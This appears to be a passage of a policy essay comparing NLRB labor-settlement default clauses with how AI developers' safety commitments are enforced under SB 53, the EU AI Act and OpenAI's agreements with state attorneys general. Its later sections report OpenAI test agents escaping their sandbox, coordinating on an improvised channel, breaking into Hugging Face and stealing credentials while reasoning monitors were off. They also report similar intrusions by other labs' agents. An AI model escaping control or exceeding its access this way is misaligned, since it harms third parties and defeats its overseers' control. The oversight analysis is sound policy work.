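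Eight days after the settlement, however, the union had asked for more information, and the company took about six months to finish responding. The agency first had to prove that this delay was a new violation, which it did before a judge in 2024 and before the Board in 2025. In May 2026 the Board held that the new violation had also broken the old settlement, and found the original allegations true by default. The company argued that too much time had passed, but the Board replied that section 10(b) limits the time to file a charge, not the time the General Counsel has to seek a default judgment.

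Mayer agreed only because precedent required it, and he urged the Board to abandon that precedent. His main complaint was about the cure period. The clause allows a default judgment only if the employer has had 14 days' notice and has failed to remedy the breach. An employer can post a notice it forgot to post, but it cannot undo a six-month delay, and the region never told the company what it could do to avoid default. Mayer therefore read the clause as covering only the specific actions a settlement requires, such as posting a notice. He also pointed out that the Board's approach has no time limit, so one new violation could reopen a case closed many years earlier. He warned that employers might stop settling on such terms.

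Mayer acknowledged that the General Counsel could draft a clause that plainly covered future violations, but the standard clause is at best unclear about them. This would be a bigger problem in an AI agreement, because some of the worst breaches would be impossible to cure. A developer that released a model before finishing the promised safety tests could still run them, but it could not undo what people had already done with the model.

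The immediate consequences for the telephone company were mild. It had already carried out the settlement's other terms, so the Board ordered it only to stop violating the Act in these ways. But because of the second violation, the company is now under a Board order, much as it would have been from the start under a formal settlement.

### Choosing the remedy

After a default, the agency can ask for a full remedy for the original violation, an order that the employer carry out the settlement, or a combination of the two. Solomon's 2011 model clause mentioned only a full remedy, but the Board sometimes ordered employers to carry out the settlement anyway. In October 2021, the Board found that the US Postal Service had not paid a union steward in Florida the money due under a settlement and ordered the Postal Service to comply in full, according to the NLRB's *Regions 12 and 15 Win USPS Board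 Decision Using Default Language*.

Abruzzo (2022), in *Update on Efforts to Secure Full Remedies in Settlements*, wrote this choice into the clause itself. Under her version, the Regional Director could elect a full remedy "and/or" an order to perform specified terms of the settlement. Abruzzo still expected regions to seek a full remedy in most cases, but gave two examples in which performance might be better:

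- A fired worker gives up the right to return in exchange for extra money and spends it on moving to another job. An order to reinstate that worker would then be impractical.
- A settlement provides for the training of managers, which the Board did not order as a remedy at the time. A full remedy would leave the training out, so only an order to perform the settlement could secure it.

The second example matters most for AI because a developer might promise things that no regulator or court could otherwise require, such as early access for outside testers. If a breach only revived the original claim, the public would lose those promises just when the developer had shown it needed to be held to them.

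Abruzzo issued the new wording five months after the Third Circuit's ruling. It would have let a Regional Director ask for only the missing text message, but would not have required it. Regions did not always use the new wording. The telephone and plumbing companies' settlements both came after her memorandum but contain the older wording. Cowen has since rescinded the memorandum, and his guidance on default clauses does not discuss the choice of remedy.

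### From a required clause to an optional one

Until 2011, regions were supposed to use default clauses mainly for employers that seemed likely to break their promises. Solomon then told the regions to include one in every informal settlement, after a survey found that the five regions already proposing them routinely were settling cases at roughly the rate the agency wanted.

Regions seldom used the clauses. Rubenstein (2014) reported in *New NLRB Deal Terms Not Spurring Default Orders, GC Says* that the agency had sought default judgments in less than 1% of approved settlements since January 2011. That could mean that the clauses made employers keep their word, but it could also mean that most employers would have complied anyway or that regions let breaches go. The New Jersey office waited more than a year after its last deadline, which suggests that regions do not rush to enforce the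 clauses.

The policy then changed with the agency's leadership. After the Board's majority changed in 2017, the agency disfavored default clauses but did not forbid them, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. In 2021, the NLRB announced that Abruzzo had directed regions to use them again. By 2022, a Regional Director had to consult headquarters before leaving one out.

In May 2025 Cowen made the clause optional. He still encouraged regions to include it in their first proposal because it had proved effective. But he left the decision to the Regional Director and told regions they normally shouldn't lose a settlement just because the employer objected to the clause. He thought it might be warranted for repeat violators and employers paying in installments.

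That remains the policy. In January 2026 the current General Counsel complained of "impediments to settlements that all parties otherwise agree to" and promised new guidance (Carey, 2026, *Operational Priorities to Ensure Consistent, Fair, and Timely Case Resolution Across Regions*). The guidance, issued in February, left Cowen's instructions on default clauses in place. The Board also continues to enforce the clauses that employers have signed. In February it granted a default judgment against a Newark nursing home that had broken an informal settlement (NLRB, 2026).

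Mayer's proposal to stop reviving closed cases over new violations has not become a priority either. Carey's August 2026 list of the precedents she wanted the Board to reconsider, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), did not include the decisions on default clauses.

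## What happens now when a developer breaks a safety commitment?

A developer that breaks a purely voluntary safety commitment usually faces only criticism. But a few laws now turn some promises into legal duties or penalize companies that mislead people about them.

### Pledges without penalties

Sixteen companies had signed the White House's eight commitments by July 2024, but the administration created no mechanism for checking whether they kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. A company scored a point for each "yes" that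 its documents supported.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief could copy to run the model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. Some signatories also largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. The study therefore doesn't show that 11 companies broke their word, only that an outsider often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments 17 months after the first companies signed.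 An NLRB Regional Director, by contrast, needs proof that the employer has complied before closing a case. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, such as a public report from each company six months after it makes a commitment.

The wording of the commitments would also have made a breach hard to prove. The first seven companies made promises only about models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time. For companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could release many models that fell outside either definition.

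The commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit were more specific. The signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework in December 2025. The agreement provided no penalty for missing the deadline.

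The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, regularly grades nine leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In 2026, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their published promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

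A developer can change a safety framework that it wrote itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The new version also relies more on public goals and regular risk reports than on fixed conditions for stopping.

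Anthropic explained the change publicly. It said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also doubted that one company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

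That last argument may be correct, but any developer under competitive pressure could make it, and Anthropic needed nobody's approval to change its policy. An employer that has signed a labor settlement is much less able to excuse a breach this way. In *Village Plumbing*, the Board would not consider a decline in business as an excuse for failing to give four people work.

### The 2026 executive order

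The federal government has added another voluntary arrangement. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. This alarmed some federal officials, and the White House, which had resisted safety measures, began to support a few, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

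President Trump signed the resulting order on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. It works roughly as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
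3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out, or that joins and then withholds a model. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or approval process. A developer that cooperates may gain useful test results and the government's goodwill, so it has some reason to take part. But the government gave up no legal claim in return, so it has none to revive if the developer stops cooperating.

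### Laws that attach consequences to a promise

Several laws allow an authority to act when a developer breaks a safety commitment. They differ widely in what they treat as a breach and in how large the penalty can be.

| Law | Who enforces it | What counts as a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Misleading consumers about something that affects their choices | Usually no fine for a first violation; just over $50,000 for each violation of an earlier FTC order |
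| State consumer laws | Mainly state attorneys general | Deceptive or unfair business practices | $2,500 per violation in California; $10,000 in Florida |
| California's SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Not following one's own framework, not publishing or reporting what the law requires, or making misleading statements about risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General | Largely the same as in SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
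| EU AI Act | European Commission | Not meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models, or withholding documents or access | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The FTC has long used deception law against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, and it could treat safety promises the same way. If a developer told its customers that outside experts test every model before release and then skipped the tests, the FTC would not need a special AI law to bring a case. But a first case usually ends with an order to stop, and the FTC can generally seek fines only if the company later disobeys that order.

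State consumer laws allow immediate fines. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety for users and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive practices law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A $10,000 fine is tiny next to a frontier developer's revenue, but the total could be large if a court counted every misled customer as a separate violation.

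California's suit against OpenAI applies the same kind of law to promises about how a company develops its models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public when it assured them that it tested experimental models under strict control.

Deception law addresses the difference between what a company says and what it does, so a company can comply by promising less. If a developer openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did, its later conduct is hard to call deceptive. A promise of only "appropriate" testing is also hard to prove false. In federal cases, the FTC must also show that the promise mattered to consumers. That can be hard for tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, which mostly protect people who may never use the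 product and may not be why customers chose it.

### What SB 53 makes binding

A large developer can violate California's SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, even if no one was misled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices, while giving public authorities the means to check the companies' claims.

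Some of those means would help expose a broken promise. According to the text AGORA reproduces, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years. Employees who manage these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

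SB 53's enforcement provisions authorize a fine but do not mention a court order requiring a developer to keep its commitment, so a developer could pay the fine for skipping a test and still not run it. To get such an order, the Attorney General would probably have to use another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 also does not define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether skipping one promised test before releasing a model to millions of people is one violation or several.

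The 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a framework creates another gap, because the law does not expressly require publication before a change takes effect. On a literal reading, a company could relax a rule on Monday, release a model under the relaxed rule on Tuesday, and tell the public three weeks later.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has much the same structure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Its higher fine for repeat violations loosely resembles the NLRB's preference for formal settlements with repeat violators, though the NLRB's approach produces an order that a court can enforce rather than a larger fine.

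### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework.

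According to the Midas Project, OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. The safeguards were meant to stop these models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had explained that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts'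 judgment.

The Midas Project disputed both steps. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

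OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending the framework and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allowed. The amendment could have contained the same explanation as the safety report. The Midas Project's case is strongest on OpenAI's failure to do this and weakest on the claim about autonomy, since leading a benchmark does not prove that a model can work alone for long enough to be dangerous. But if the framework requires the safeguards whenever the cybersecurity risk is high, OpenAI broke its own rule regardless of the model's autonomy.

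Under SB 53, a court decides that question only if the Attorney General sues. The law excuses a company's misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading of its framework might therefore protect it from a claim that it misled the public about its compliance, but not from a claim that it failed to comply. A court might also borrow from contract law, where judges often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

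The state has not publicly taken up the accusation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations because OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised in a separate compliance document (Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026)). Since May OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without the promised risk ratings. The company again said it was confident it had complied. Later that month Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed the company, but the investigation he described concerned the Hugging Face intrusion. His office added only that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing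 Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

The Midas Project can publish its accusation and send it to the Attorney General, who doesn't have to answer. SB 53 gives it no right of appeal, whereas a worker can appeal if a Regional Director dismisses their charge.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not have to be reported

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, but California said that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

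- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

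The intrusion caused no reported deaths or injuries, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion, which leaves only the fourth kind of incident. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to this kind, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to bring out this sort of deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had not asked them to escape, so the exclusion may not have applied. Even then, somebody would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had grown.

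Legislators had narrowed the law late in the process. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The same changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the framework promised particular controls and the developer did not apply them, it would have violated the law even if it had no incident to report. Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the statutes listed on the complaint's first page do not include SB 53.

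### Proposals to strengthen California's law

On August 21, a month after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI did not support the bill until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

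OpenAI's request for more regulation could also help it commercially. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, said the added costs would fall more heavily on smaller developers and could protect established ones from competition. He thought the new rules might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

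In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

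The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state, rather than the companies, set minimum safety standards. They would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, expand incident reporting, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

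The minimum standards would matter most for a labor-style agreement. Under SB 53, the Attorney General's claim depends largely on what a developer chose to write in its framework, so the developer can narrow the claim by rewriting the framework. It could not rewrite a standard set by the state. If the Attorney General suspended a claim based on such a standard and the developer then broke the agreement, the Attorney General could still pursue the claim.

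### What the EU code already reverts to

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties of this kind on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

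Article 55 leaves most of the details open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of them. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security promises to write a safety framework, follow it, and report to the Commission's AI Office on the risks of each covered model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

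Signing is voluntary, and the code has no fines of its own. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it is obeying the Act, because Article 55 allows it to rely on the code as evidence. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

If a signatory promises to have outside experts evaluate a model and then releases it without that evaluation, the Commission can't fine the company merely for breaking the code. But the company still owes the duties in Article 55, and it can no longer point to its compliance with the code to show that it meets them. The Commission can ask how else the company assessed the model's risks and take action if the answer is inadequate. The same is true if the company leaves the code. By contrast, a company that abandons a White House commitment goes back to having no duty at all.

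The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Its fines can also be much larger than California's. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined 3% of that, or $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

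This is still a looser arrangement than an informal labor settlement. When an employer settles, the Regional Director stops pursuing a specific accusation. But the Commission gives up nothing when a company signs the code, and it can investigate a signatory that has kept every promise. A breach changes what the company can use as evidence, but the Commission must still show that the company violated the Act. In that respect, the code resembles a labor settlement without a default clause.

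For its first year, the code worked a little more like a suspended claim. The Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply rather than accuse them of violating the Act. That period ended when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

The Act also has a gap that matters for incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an internal experiment with an unreleased model, even if the model escapes and harms somebody else.

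Article 93 comes closer to a formal settlement. Before requiring a company to act, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. As in a formal labor settlement, the company writes down what it will do, the authority closes the matter, and the company can no longer withdraw. However, Article 93 does not specify whether the Commission can reopen the matter if the company breaks its commitments.

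## Has any AI developer already signed such an agreement?

OpenAI has signed something fairly close. In October 2025 it made about twenty promises, several of them about safety, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed in return not to fight its plan to restructure. OpenAI can't withdraw from the California agreement on its own, which makes it firmer than a safety framework. But the states gave up their main threat outright instead of holding it in reserve, so there is much less to fall back on if OpenAI breaches the agreement than there would be with an informal labor settlement.

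### What the states gave up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit in charge. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept a stake in the business and paid for work in health care, education and science.

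The two states were involved because their attorneys general protect charitable assets. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits formed there. Either could have sued to stop the plan. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and Bonta pressed OpenAI, it offered to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose.

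The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, sets out Bonta's commitment in one paragraph, which says he "shall not object" to the restructuring if certain conditions are met. The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. It left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and removed the caps on investors' profits.

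The White House commitments involved no such trade. The states had something to offer OpenAI because their power over charities existed before it promised anything. But the power to stop a transaction is most useful before the transaction happens, and once OpenAI had restructured, the attorneys general had nothing left to block. The NLRB, by contrast, can still prosecute an employer for two firings long after a settlement, because the firings have already happened and the workers can still get their jobs back.

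### What OpenAI promised

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' profits. OpenAI's central promise is that on "safety and security issues", its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If a new model could earn billions but tests suggested that it would help people make a pathogen, the directors could not count the lost revenue as a reason to release it. OpenAI had to write this rule into its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document.

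The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board enforces the rule inside OpenAI. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety-related actions, and to send Bonta a copy.

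Several other promises make these powers more usable or easier to check:

- Within a year, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company would give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagreed about what was reasonable, the Foundation's board would decide.
- The company would publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.
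- Senior company officials would be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year.

OpenAI also agreed that the company would publish and follow the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, welcomed this commitment but argued that the Charter would legally bind the company only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done.

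The Foundation's control could also end. It appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares, called Class N, and under the memorandum it keeps that power only as long as it holds those shares. The Foundation's board decides whether to give them up, and nearly all its members are also directors of the company.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the California agreement

The memorandum is only six pages long, and it leaves out most of what the NLRB's standard default clause spells out.

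| | Informal labor settlement with a default clause | California's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority gave up | Prosecuting the original violation, while the employer complies | Opposing the restructuring |
| Cure period | 14 days after notice of a breach | None |
| Consequence of a breach | The Board may treat the original allegations as admitted and order a full remedy | None stated; disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court |
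| Duration | The case stays closed only while the employer complies | Until both sides agree in writing to end it |

The memorandum sets a fixed notice period only for corporate changes, not for breaches. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. He also gets advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, though with no set number of days. He cannot veto a change, so he would have to persuade a court to stop one he disliked. The memorandum has no clause on amendments, so OpenAI presumably needs his consent to alter its promises.

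It is unclear whether a breach would allow the state to object again. Bonta's agreement not to object depended on three conditions: that OpenAI had left out no important facts, that nothing changed enough to make its information out of date, and that the nonprofit's board approved the plan. He also relied on OpenAI's description of what it would do. If OpenAI had misled him about its plans, he could argue that the agreement never bound him. That argument would be much weaker if OpenAI kept its promises for two years and then stopped, because no clause returns the state to its earlier position.

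Suing OpenAI to make it keep a promise looks more realistic. The memorandum introduces its terms with the words "It is therefore agreed", both sides accept the court's authority over disputes, and Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". He could, for instance, ask the court to make OpenAI publish an overdue report, though no clause guarantees him such an order. OpenAI might also argue that some of the terms only describe its plans, since the memorandum labels them "representations".

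Bonta could also act under charity law. *Not For Private Gain* argues that an attorney general could step in if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This power does not depend on the memorandum, so it is the closest equivalent in OpenAI's agreement to the law behind a labor settlement. But the restructuring narrowed it, because the nonprofit now controls less of the business.

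### Delaware's statement

Delaware Attorney General Jennings obtained nearly the same promises. The main ones missing are to keep OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California. In form, though, the Delaware document is a statement that she does not object, which she issued on condition that OpenAI make the commitments.

Delaware's published summary lists no penalty, cure period or procedure for a breach. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, from the newsletter Obsolete, reports that both states made their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to go to court in a dispute. If so, Jennings could argue that a broken promise cancels her non-objection, but like Bonta, she would then be objecting to a restructuring that had already happened.

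Jennings might still be the more important enforcer. The Foundation's directors owe their duties under Delaware law, so any court hearing a claim that they had neglected the mission would apply that law. Shortly after the restructuring, she told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### The first year

In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The best evidence against this came in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted.

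Kolter's testimony shows that the committee uses its powers, but not how much difference the agreement has made. The committee existed before the restructuring, and the memorandum preserved the authority it already had. OpenAI has not said publicly which releases it delayed, for how long, or why.

OpenAI also met the one-year deadline for adding a second Foundation-only director. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October, calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI was responding to bad publicity. That may be true, but Christiano is a stronger choice than required, since the agreement set no standard of expertise. The review's stronger objection is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards, so they oversee decisions they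 helped to make.

Not For Private Gain (2026) went through the agreement point by point in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five of twenty commitments and "presumed" it compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found one partly met and one uncertain, and thought it too early to judge two, including the second director. It called the remaining three "potentially noncompliant":

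- **Considering only the mission.** The rule is in the certificate of incorporation, but the coalition doubted that the company was following it in practice.
- **Staff and resources.** It found no public sign that the safety committee, made up of part-time directors, had any dedicated staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive.
- **Independent directors.** Most directors of the company are supposed to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only director who is an employee or manager. But the coalition found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The company's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's judgment.

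These ratings come from longtime critics of the restructuring, but they are fairly cautious. The coalition's main complaint was that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, and it did not accuse the company of definitely breaching any of them. Neither the contract setting out the committee's approval right nor the agreement on staff and resources is public. As of September, the company had not published its first annual report, which was due around the end of October.

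The *Report Card* goes further than the agreement in places. It faults OpenAI for dissolving several safety teams, but OpenAI never promised the states that it would keep a particular team. It also treats staffing the safety committee as a requirement in itself, but the memorandum requires the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation's board never asks for more staff, the company has arguably complied.

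OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control, as Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote when the restructuring closed. At the Musk trial, however, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. The answer was still odd, because his board has the power to stop a release.

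### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agreement's hardest challenge so far began in May 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to isolate started communicating on an improvised message board. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but said they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

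The agents then got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the unauthorized channel took part. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

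OpenAI has since said that the safety committee will oversee its investigation. In August it paused many training and testing jobs for its next model, Astra, until they met stricter security rules. Agents from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems, but the coalition argues that those cases were less serious and were caused by mistakes in the test setup.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promises to the states. The central promise is about what directors may consider, so a breach would depend on why they acted. If they knew about the escaped agents and let the tests continue in order to protect a launch date, they broke it. If nobody told them, the company may have been careless without breaking this promise. The public does not know whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs. An NLRB Regional Director can judge compliance much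 more easily, because anyone can see whether an employer has taken a fired worker back.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum names as the court for disputes. But he did not present the case as a dispute over the memorandum. The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance statute, not the charity law behind the 2025 agreement, and its opening pages do not mention the agreement.

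The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from its experimental models and testing them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants civil penalties, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and "abatement" (an order to remove a danger to the public). Boone reported that OpenAI says the suit singles it out.

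Bonta's public explanation closely resembled the promise he obtained in 2025. "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," he wrote in his newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the directors did that, they violated the rule that they consider only the mission, but Bonta would have to prove what they had considered. The laws he chose let him rely on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did, and seek penalties that the memorandum does not provide.

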